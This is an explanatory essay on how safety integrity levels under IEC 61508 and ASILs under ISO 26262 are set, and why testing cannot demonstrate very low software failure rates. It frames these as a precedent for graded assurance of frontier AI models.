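# Safety integrity levels as a precedent for graded AI assurance

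## How a safety integrity level is set

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 that engineers give to an automatic protective function, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical reactor. A function with a higher grade must fail less often, and its builders must use stricter methods and produce stronger evidence that it works. The grades come from IEC 61508, a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable protection systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. Refineries, railways, nuclear plants and machine builders use versions of the standard, and carmakers use a related scheme, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) of ISO 26262.

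Some researchers now propose that a developer or regulator could give an AI model a level that sets how much assurance it needs, as engineers do for protection systems. Assurance here means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Judging the proposal requires knowing how engineers set a level. The calculation is short, but it depends on much that people have already settled about the machine.

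### The basic terms

These standards define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Functional safety is the part that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. In an IEC example reproduced in Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?*, a heat sensor in the windings of an electric motor provides functional safety by cutting the power before the motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same danger, but it is not functional safety, because it does not have to detect anything or act. According to *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, designers should look for other ways to remove or reduce a hazard, such as an inherently safe design, before relying on functional safety.

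A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* takes both definitions from IEC 61511, the standard's version for process plants.

A safety function is a defined action that keeps equipment safe or brings it to a safe state. In a typical example from IEC's (2022) overview of the standard, a particular valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent the vessel from rupturing. Engineers determine what the function must do by analysing the hazards, and how dependably it must do it by assessing the risk. In IEC's example, the valve must reach SIL 2 and make a rupture 150 times less frequent. The level therefore applies to the whole function, from the pressure sensor through the logic to the valve.

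### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or breakdown, such as a corroded contact or a stuck valve. Nobody can predict when it will happen, but an engineer with enough records of similar components can estimate the rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, quotes an ISO report's statement that a systematic failure happens with probability 1 once those conditions hold.

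A spare unit is a good defence against wear, but not against a mistake it shares with the main unit. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, gives the example of the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two navigation units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which had different requirements. In flight, the software had to store a number in a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same 72 milliseconds later, for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

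Engineers therefore defend against random and systematic failures differently. For random failures, HSE, the British safety regulator, lists reliable hardware, duplicated channels and fault detection. Fault detection includes proof tests, in which staff exercise the safety function to uncover hidden faults. For systematic failures, HSE lists a properly managed process from the first hazard study to the last modification, independence between systems, and diversity, which means using different technologies for the same job.

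IEC's overview cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems in process plants and machinery. The investigators traced 44% of them primarily to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 20% to changes after commissioning, and 15% to operation and maintenance. The sample is small, but in roughly two thirds of the incidents the fault was present before the system entered service.

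According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but systematic failures demanded far more attention as systems grew more complex, which prompted the idea of a SIL. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of Norwegian university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, argues that a reliability target alone is not enough for a system full of software, because calculated failure probabilities mainly cover hardware. A SIL therefore includes required development methods as well as a reliability target.

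### Why there are two tables

The number depends on how often the safety function is needed. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) explains this with a car. An airbag may sit idle for years, and a faulty one does no harm until there is a crash, so the relevant measure is the chance that it fails when needed, called its probability of failure on demand (PFD). Steering is in use whenever the car moves, and its failure leads directly to an accident, so the relevant measure is how often it fails. IEC 61508 sets the boundary between the two cases at one demand a year and has a separate table for each.

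For functions that have to act no more than once a year ("low demand mode"):

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For functions in frequent or continuous use:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Approximate mean time to failure |
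|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

Foord and colleagues add the last column of each table, which is not in the standard, because plant engineers find it easier to use. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD, so a function that fails on one demand in 100 makes the accident 100 times rarer.

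The hourly figures are ten thousand times smaller than the figures per demand almost entirely because the units differ, though Carrone describes them as ten thousand times stricter. A year has 8,760 hours, so a function with 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour fails about once in 10,000 years. At one demand a year, where the two tables meet, a function that fails on 10⁻⁴ of demands also lets through one accident in 10,000 years, so the tables agree.

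A little algebra connects them. Suppose a function suffers dangerous failures at a rate λ, and staff test it at intervals of length T. A hidden failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the chance that the function is out of action at any given moment is about λT/2. That is its PFD. King (2013), in *SIL Determination*, takes λ = 0.04 a year and a yearly test, which gives a PFD of 0.02. With one demand in ten years, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year. But with 100 demands a year the same multiplication gives two accidents a year, which cannot be right, since the function itself breaks only once in 25 years. For a function with a single channel, King gives a formula that holds for any demand rate D:

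accident frequency = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

When D is small, this reduces to the simple product D × λT/2. When D is large, the accident frequency levels off at the failure rate λ, because a demand arrives soon after every failure.

Using the wrong table can lead to a higher SIL than a plant needs. King describes a drum on an oil and gas plant that collects liquid from waste gas, with a safety function to prevent overpressure. The analysts had expected demands to be rare, but operations staff told them to expect about 22 a year. A bursting disc and a pressure-relief pin valve backed up the function, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and any release had a 1 in 5 chance of igniting. For the accident to happen less than once in a million years, the function could fail at most 10⁻⁶ ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2) = 0.05 times a year, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is SIL 1. The low-demand calculation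 would have given a PFD of 0.0023 and so required SIL 2, which costs more to design, install and maintain.

The same piece of equipment can have different levels for different hazards. Foord and colleagues imagine a function that fails once in 50 years and guards against two hazards, one arising 25 times a year and the other once in ten years. For the frequent hazard, its failure rate puts it at SIL 1. The frequent demands also test the function about every two weeks (0.04 years), so its probability of failure on demand for the rare hazard is 0.04 ÷ (2 × 50) = 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. They report that using one term for both measures has caused considerable confusion.

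### Working out a level

The draft third edition of Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), describes several ways to choose a level. Some are coarse, such as a risk graph, a branching diagram in which a few judgements about likelihood and consequence determine the SIL. Layer of protection analysis, common in process plants, credits each independent safeguard with a numerical risk reduction. Foord and colleagues find that all the methods share the same reasoning. The assessor estimates the risk without the function, decides what risk is tolerable, subtracts what other safeguards contribute, and assigns the remaining risk reduction to the function.

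Take a vessel whose pressure rises past its safe limit once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Suppose that every such event would cause a fatal accident if nothing intervened, that the vessel has no other protection, and that the people responsible will tolerate 5 × 10⁻⁵ such accidents a year, or one in 20,000 years. Then:

required PFD = tolerable accident frequency ÷ demand rate = (5 × 10⁻⁵) ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

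The function may fail on no more than one demand in 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. Demands come less than once a year, so the first table applies. In that table, 5 × 10⁻⁴ is in the band for SIL 3.

Real allocations also take account of other safeguards and of the fact that most dangerous events do not kill anyone. Foord and colleagues report that a relief valve usually provides a risk reduction factor of 100, provided that it is independent of the other safeguards. If one were fitted to this vessel, the safety function would have to supply a factor of only 20, which is SIL 1. In an exercise from The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples*, one plant failure in ten leads to a death, so a tolerable death rate of 10⁻⁵ a year allows 10⁻⁴ failures a year to get past the protection. The plant fails 0.05 times a year, so the required PFD is 2 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2.

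High levels are rare in practice. In an assessment of 300 functions on an offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues call reasonably typical, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. If an assessment results in SIL 3 or 4, they advise the engineers to ask whether the plant relies too heavily on its protection system, and they treat the result as a sign that the process needs redesign. By that advice, the owners of the vessel should fit the relief valve before they consider a SIL 3 shutdown system. Lundteigen and Rausand associate SIL 3 with last-line defences, such as the isolation of oil wells, and SIL 4 with critical functions in railway signalling.

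### What the calculation takes for granted

The division is easy to do and check. It is harder to obtain the two numbers and establish what the result refers to. Doing so requires a bounded function, a known demand rate, a defined safe state and an agreed tolerable risk.

Opening the valve within 2 seconds at 2.6 bar is a bounded function. It has one relevant input, one action and a time limit, so two engineers watching a test will agree on whether it failed. The equipment involved is also bounded, though it can include more than one expects. HSE counts everything the function needs as part of the safety-related system, including power supplies. If an operator has to respond to an alarm, the operator is also part of the system, and typically has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to act correctly. Engineers can include all of these parts in the probability of failure on demand (PFD) because they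 can list them.

The level also depends on the demand rate, which here is how often the vessel overpressures. If that happened once a year instead of once in ten, the same tolerable frequency would require a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the function would move up to SIL 4. At once in a hundred years it would drop to SIL 2. A tenfold error in this estimate therefore shifts the result by a whole level, and Foord and colleagues warn that the estimate is difficult without excellent records of past incidents. King's analysts got theirs from staff with years of experience on similar plants. Under HSE guidance, nobody may claim that an ordinary control system, one outside the safety-related equipment, has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in eleven years. If such a system causes the overpressure, the example's rate of once in ten years is already close to the lowest that an engineer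 could claim.

The function aims to put the equipment into a safe state, which for many machines is simply "off". Under the de-energize-to-trip design rule that Carrone describes, a loss of power puts the equipment into that state, so many faults in the protection do no harm. HSE mentions plants where safety instead needs continued action, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that halts a reaction, and there the protection depends on reliable supplies. The calculation is harder still for functions that act after an accident has begun, such as fire and gas detection. Some harm may already have occurred, and events may still develop in several directions, so Foord and colleagues suggest that specialists estimate the likelihood of each outcome separately.

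Engineering alone cannot determine the tolerable risk. IEC defines it as risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society", and the standard prescribes no figure, so companies and regulators choose their own. One example scheme in Foord and colleagues allows accidents with up to three deaths fewer than 3 times in a million years, and accidents with four or five deaths fewer than 2 times. Analysts then have to divide the total among the hazards. In the *Safety Critical Systems Handbook*, when ten hazards threaten the same place, each is allotted a tenth. A strict target can lead to a very demanding requirement. In a study of a gas compressor, a target of 10⁻⁷ a year and a worst-case event frequency of 10⁻² led to a required probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁵, the most demanding figure in the low-demand table. Such a target can reasonably be questioned,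 but once the parties have agreed on it, the required level can be calculated.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model may draft a contract, write software or operate a computer for a user.

A frontier model also differs from a shutdown system in that it is trained rather than specified. The engineer of the pressure vessel's shutdown system first writes down what it must do, then builds hardware and code to do it, and checks the result against the written statement. The developer of a frontier model chooses a neural network design, a large body of data and a measure of success. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often many billions of them, until its outputs score well on that measure. The developer may also write a description of how the model ought to behave and train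 the model towards it, but nobody writes the rules that determine which output a given input produces.

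## How levels came to dictate software development methods, 1987 to 2018

Unlike a frontier model, the software in an ordinary shutdown system follows rules that someone wrote, but it still fitted badly into a scheme built around failure rates. In the 1980s plant owners increasingly used computers for safety functions that relays and hard-wired logic had performed. Engineers could estimate how often a relay would stick, but they had no comparable figure for a program. As a substitute, safety standards tied each level to a list of development methods.

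### From national guidance to IEC 61508

In Britain, HSE issued a small booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981 and fuller guidelines on "programmable electronic systems" in 1987. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) reports that feedback on the guidelines revealed a demand for a general standard. Early experience with computer control had been poor. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), evidently written while the standard was still a draft, lists poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for validating software, and documents that nobody had properly checked against the plant. Almost all of these are failings of people and procedures, so it is not surprising that the remedy was largely procedural.

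German engineers had their own scheme, which Industrial Automation India's *Life before IEC/EN 61508* (2023) traces to the Seveso disaster of 10 July 1976. A chemical plant north of Milan with no automatic cooling or warning system overheated, and dioxin contaminated 1,800 hectares. In 1989 the German standards body DIN published DIN V 19250, which introduced the risk graph and used a qualitative description of risk to sort protective equipment into eight requirement classes. Classes 2 and 3 later corresponded to SIL 1, class 4 to SIL 2, classes 5 and 6 to SIL 3, and class 7 to SIL 4. The document was influential for its size. A later edition, DIN's *Control technology; fundamental safety aspects to be considered for measurement and control* (1994), ran to 16 pages and was still only a pre-standard.

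The international project began under the number IEC 1508. By 1995 the draft had four levels with numerical bands, although it measured failures in continuous use per year rather than per hour. Brazendale expected IEC to publish the software part in late 1996 and the last parts in late 1997, but IEC published the first edition in 1998 and 2000. Industrial Automation India gives the date as 2001, which fits the standard's European adoption better than the international edition. The German versions that DIN lists are from late 2002. In May 2002, Process Engineering's *Safety standards* reported that IEC 61508 had just replaced the 1987 guidelines as the basis for design in Britain, though HSE had yet to amend its own guidance.

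### Why software has methods instead of a number

The hardware levels are based on arithmetic. Brazendale reproduces a table from the 1995 draft in which a single-channel controller that detects most of its own faults can serve at SIL 1 if staff test it every 48 months, and at SIL 2 if they test it every 6 months. A single channel's probability of failure on demand is proportional to the test interval, so testing eight times as often gives most of the tenfold improvement between levels. For one type of controller with two channels, either of which can shut the plant down, the interval falls from 16 months to 5. Protection is lost only when both channels have failed, and the chance of that varies roughly with the square of the interval, so testing 3.2 times as often makes it about ten times less likely.

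Carrone explains that adding up random failure rates does not work for software, because software does not wear out and all its faults are therefore systematic. Brazendale adds that a computer-based system has too many failure modes to test completely, so the emphasis should be on preventing mistakes rather than finding them at the end. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, no method of quantifying the failure probability of complex software had won wide acceptance, so assurance came to depend on standards that describe how to design, implement and maintain it.

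Hardware engineers treat the SIL as a target and show that their calculated failure rate falls within its band. Software engineers look up the SIL's column in a set of tables to find the methods that the IEC recommends for that level.

Each method has one of four marks at each level:

- HR means highly recommended. Developers who leave the method out should explain why and agree the reason with the assessor.
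- R means recommended, but less strongly.
- A dash means that IEC has no recommendation for or against the method.
- NR means positively not recommended. Developers who use the method should justify it to the assessor.

These rows come from IEC's December 1997 draft of the software part:

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal methods (detailed design) | R | HR | HR | HR |
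| Formal methods (detailed design) | – | R | R | HR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration (software architecture) | – | NR | NR | NR |

Semi-formal methods include diagrams and tables with fixed meanings, such as a chart of every state a controller can be in and every event that moves it between states. Formal methods use mathematical notation, which lets engineers prove properties of a design. Dynamic reconfiguration means the software rearranges itself while running, for example to work around a fault.

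The tables leave developers more freedom than they may seem to. In detailed design, formal and semi-formal methods are alternatives to structured methods, an older family of design techniques marked HR at every level. Developers have to satisfy only one of the alternatives, so on a literal reading a SIL 4 team could choose structured methods and never write a proof. The term "formal methods" also covers a family of techniques, and in 2024 IEC published a separate specification on the use of mathematical and logical techniques for software.

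Testing requirements also rise with the level. The 1997 draft has one row for tests based on the structure of the code. The version that Parasoft, a maker of testing tools, reproduces has four rows, which set out how much of the code the tests should exercise. Suppose a program opens a valve if the pressure is high and the vessel is not under maintenance:

- Statement coverage means that the tests run every instruction. A single test in which the valve opens is enough here. Full statement coverage is highly recommended from SIL 2.
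- Branch coverage means that the tests take every decision both ways. It needs another test in which the valve stays shut. Full branch coverage is highly recommended from SIL 3.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that the tests show each condition changing the outcome on its own. It needs three tests: one in which the valve opens, one in which only the pressure condition keeps it shut, and one in which only the maintenance condition does. Full MC/DC is highly recommended at SIL 4.

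### Rigour, independence and systematic capability

Because teams can apply the same method with more or less care, IEC added an advisory scale of rigour in the 2010 edition. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), The 61508 Association's guide for assessors and developers, reproduces the scale. The lowest grade covers work with few or no objective criteria for acceptance, such as testing guided by judgement. The middle grade requires objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a coverage measure. The highest grade requires systematic reasoning that the software has the desired property, as in a formal proof. The lowest grade is enough for SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 3 calls for the middle grade where it is available, and SIL 4 calls for the highest grade available.

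The recommended methods for writing the software requirements document depend on the level. At SIL 1 and 2, carefully structured ordinary language may be acceptable. At SIL 3, semi-formal methods and computer-aided specification tools are highly recommended, as is tracing each requirement in both directions between the whole system and the software. At SIL 4, formal methods are also highly recommended.

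Assessors must also be more independent of the project as the level rises. SIL 1 requires at least an independent person, meaning someone who took no part in the activities being assessed and has no direct responsibility for them. SIL 4 requires an independent organisation with separate management and resources, though a large company may be able to supply one internally. For SIL 2 the choice is between an independent person and an independent department, and for SIL 3 it is between an independent department and an independent organisation. The stricter choice becomes more appropriate when the design is complex or novel, or when the developers have little experience of similar designs.

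This work determines a component's systematic capability, a rating from 1 to 4 for how well its makers have guarded against systematic failures. In general, a safety function's SIL can be no higher than the lowest rating among its components. Suppose a shutdown function has a calculated probability of failure on demand of 4 × 10⁻⁴, within the SIL 3 band. If its sensor and logic unit have a systematic capability of 3 but its valve controller has only 2, the function is limited to SIL 2, even with more reliable hardware. The function must also meet a separate rule on minimum redundancy.

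### The gap between methods and failure rates

The standard does not show that software written by the SIL 3 methods will meet the SIL 3 failure rate. IEC warns in a note to the 1997 draft that selecting techniques from the tables "does not guarantee by itself that the required safety integrity will be achieved". It tells assessors to also consider whether the methods work well together, whether the developers fully understand them and whether they suit the problem. IEC adds that it cannot give a universally correct formula for combining the methods.

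IEC claims that, other things being equal, an HR method should be more effective than an R method at preventing or controlling faults. But it does not say how much more effective, while the numerical bands differ by a factor of ten from one level to the next. In the draft's nine-row table for detailed design, only the marks for computer-aided design tools and defensive programming (code that checks for abnormal values) change between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and only the mark for formal methods changes between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Marks in other tables also change, and assessors expect more thorough work at higher levels, but IEC offers no measurements to show that all the changes together make failures ten times rarer, rather than two or fifty times.

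Carrone argues that if a SIL defines the safety a system needs, the same SIL should be used to test whether the system has achieved that level of safety. But if developers cannot derive a software failure rate with confidence, they may be unable to prove they have met the target.

Two other standards avoid the problem by not specifying a software failure rate. The aviation standard DO-178C states that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures" (quoted in Lohn, 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*). The American military standard MIL-STD-882E rules out basing the failure probability of a single software function on historical data. Aviation nevertheless has five levels of software assurance, from A to E. A graded scheme can therefore set different methods for different risks without attributing a particular failure rate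 to those methods.

There is still a good case for using the methods in the tables. The HSE incident study traced most failures to mistakes in specification, design and later changes, and many of the recommended methods are aimed at those activities. However, this finding does not supply the missing number.

### How ISO 26262 assigns a level

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, an adaptation of IEC 61508 for road vehicles, in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A, the least demanding, to D. As *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains, engineers look up the level in a predefined table, without first calculating an admissible failure rate as they do under IEC 61508.

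They begin with a hazard, such as a car steering itself without a command, and judge it on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the driver or others could still avoid harm. Lohn summarises the classes as follows:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
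|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The level assigned to each of the 36 combinations follows from the sum of its three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals give no ASIL, and the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. Half of the combinations fall into that group, and only one gives ASIL D.

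Lohn's examples of ASIL D include some self-steering failures. He does not list their classes, but an analyst might assign them as follows. At high speed, the car could leave its lane and hit oncoming traffic, so survival is uncertain (S3). Cars often travel at such speeds (E4). The driver has too little time to correct the steering (C3). The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D.

Failed brake lights are one of his examples of ASIL B. A collision from behind could cause severe injuries that people would probably survive (S2). Drivers brake in traffic on most journeys (E4). The driver behind can usually see that the gap is closing and slow down (C2). The total is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, which is ASIL B. An analyst who expected worse injuries and chose S3 would reach ASIL C. Analysts can disagree like this about any of the three ratings, and a change of one class can move the result by a whole level.

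The pattern resembles the IEC calculation in one respect. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. Adding class numbers works similarly, as if each step in severity, exposure or controllability changed the risk by the same factor.

### Hardware targets and software methods

ISO 26262's numerical failure targets cover only random hardware failures. Lohn gives approximate hourly rates of 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D, 10⁻⁷ for both C and B, and 10⁻⁶ for A, although the standard sets no hardware target for A. Moving from B to C therefore brings stricter methods but leaves the target rate unchanged. ISO 26262 has no official conversion to SILs, and published comparisons differ. Lohn matches ASIL D with SIL 4, while others match it with SIL 3.

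ISO 26262 again uses tables of methods for software. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counts 75 techniques in the software part. Each is marked ++ for highly recommended, + for recommended or o for no recommendation, and the scale has no counterpart to IEC's "not recommended". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the table for handling errors. Graceful degradation, which prioritizes some functions so that a failure does less harm, is recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy, in which separate software paths do the same job, has no recommendation at B, is recommended at C and is highly recommended at D. A team can follow all of these recommendations for ASIL D without anyone estimating how often the software will fail.

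### Splitting a requirement

Developing a whole system to ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between independent elements, a practice called decomposition. Lohn notes that two ASIL B elements can together meet an ASIL D requirement, and that an ASIL A and an ASIL B element can together meet an ASIL C requirement. In the steering example, one element could control the steering motor while another, with its own sensor and processor, cuts the motor's power if the steering force exceeds a safe limit. The car would steer itself dangerously only if both failed.

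If A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the parts add up to the level of the whole, so the two ASIL B elements add up to ASIL D (2 + 2 = 4). The rule is modelled on a probability calculation. If two protections each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. Software has no established failure rates to multiply, so for software the rule is a convention.

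Two elements can together meet a higher level only if they are independent, as the failure of the identical navigation units on Ariane 5 showed. According to Brazendale, the 1995 IEC draft allowed the SILs of two protection systems to be added only if the systems measured and controlled different quantities, used different technologies, shared no parts whose failure could disable both, were physically separate, and had different maintenance and test procedures. ISO 26262 likewise requires evidence of independence. When an ASIL D function is split between two ASIL B elements, engineers must still integrate them under the ASIL D rules and meet the ASIL D hardware target for the function as a whole.

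ASILs keep the SIL's central idea that greater risk requires stricter methods and stronger evidence. They drop the tolerable accident frequency, the demand rate and the single failure band for the whole function. They also explicitly take into account the driver's ability to control a fault. Lohn points out that automation will make drivers less available to intervene, which will move some systems to higher ASILs. A fault that an attentive driver could easily control (C1) becomes uncontrollable (C3) if nobody is driving, and by the table its level can rise by two steps even though the equipment fails no more often.

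## What testing can and cannot show about a failure rate, 1993 to 2011

The method tables don't show how often software built to a given level will fail. An engineer could try to measure this by running the program and counting its failures. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) recall in *Confidence* that some specialists in the 1970s thought such measurement made no sense, arguing that software fails systematically and that its "reliability" is therefore meaningless.

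The element of chance in software failure comes from the inputs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, agreed that a program is either correct or incorrect, but pointed out that it receives inputs unpredictably. If one in 10,000 of the demands on a shutdown system triggers a fault, the system's failure rate is one in 10,000 demands, even though each of those triggering demands is certain to cause a failure. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions it meets in use. A new profile can change the rate even if the code stays the same.

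By the 1990s the main dispute was whether anyone could confirm rates as low as the standards called for.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a function fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the true figure is below p, testers need a run so long that a function as bad as p would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

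e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ p ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that a probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 failure-free demands. For a system in continuous use, showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ an hour takes about 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or 34,000 years. For 99% confidence, these figures rise to about 46,000 demands and 4.6 × 10⁸ hours.

IEC 61508 itself includes figures of this kind. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports, an annex gives the failure-free running needed for each level, aimed at the stricter end of each band. At 95% confidence the rule gives:

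| SIL | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 × 10⁶ (340 years) |
| 2 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁷ (3,400 years) |
| 3 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁸ (34,000 years) |
| 4 | 300,000 | 3 × 10⁹ (340,000 years) |

Showing that a function falls somewhere inside its band takes a tenth as much testing as showing that it meets the band's stricter limit. For SIL 1 in continuous use, that is still 34 years of testing on one machine. Thomas (2003), in the conference talk *Issues in Safety Assurance*, put the practical limit of even "heroic" testing at about 10⁻⁴ failures an hour with 99% confidence, ten times the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

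Failure rates per demand are much easier to test. A real vessel may overpressure once in ten years, but if engineers can simulate the event in a minute, they can run 30,000 tests in three weeks. Butler and Finelli found the same exception in their calculations, but set it aside because the flight-control systems they were concerned with read ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argued that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and Ashmore warned that developers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

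The rule holds only if the tests are independent and follow the operational profile, the testers recognise every failure, and the program stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Repairing a fault found in testing may introduce a worse one, so testers who want to rely on the rule have to start counting again after a repair.

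Computers later became fast enough to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcomed this but observed that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the method of judging each output is correct. If that method cannot detect a type of error, running more tests will not reveal it.

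### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years, and they can rarely afford more than ten.

The target is strict because even a very low failure rate adds up over many machines and years of use. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for aviation's similar limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

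One proposed shortcut was a reliability growth model. Testers record how the failure rate falls as they repair faults, fit a curve and extend it to predict the rate after further repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Their flight system read ten inputs a second and needed a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted curve reached that figure after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running the program. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

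Testing finds the faults that cause frequent errors first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less, whichever curve is fitted to the data. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Another shortcut was to have several teams write the same program separately. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two fail together in about 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs. At one run a second, a system that follows the majority would fail about 10⁻⁸ times an hour, and testers could check each version in about five weeks. But the whole gain depends on the failures being independent. Butler and Finelli calculated that without this assumption, the hourly failure probability could be as high as about 10⁻².

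Littlewood and Strigini cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who obtained 27 separately written versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation Littlewood and Strigini offered is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one team is likely to defeat another. Separate versions can still help, but measuring how rarely they fail together takes as long as measuring any other very rare failure. The same difficulty affects ASIL decomposition when both elements are software.

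### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate λ, and an observer who starts with no reason to prefer one value of λ to another. After the test, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀), so high rates have become implausible. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that belief gives:

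chance of t more failure-free hours = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. The chance falls to 9% for another 10,000 hours and 0.1% for another million. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program a 50% chance of completing a billion more.

Engineers usually know more than this observer, because they know who built the program and how. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged this and calculated how much the extra knowledge would have to contribute. Suppose the program must have a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning a 50% chance of running that long, and it has completed 1,000 hours without failing. In their example, an observer can conclude that the program meets the requirement only if, before the test, they already gave it a 46%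 chance of running for a million hours. The test adds only about four percentage points.

A development method's past success gives only limited support for such a strong starting belief. Suppose a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in each of n projects. For an observer who began with no opinion of the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 92%, so the chance of failure is still one in twelve. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone has established that all ten products met the target.

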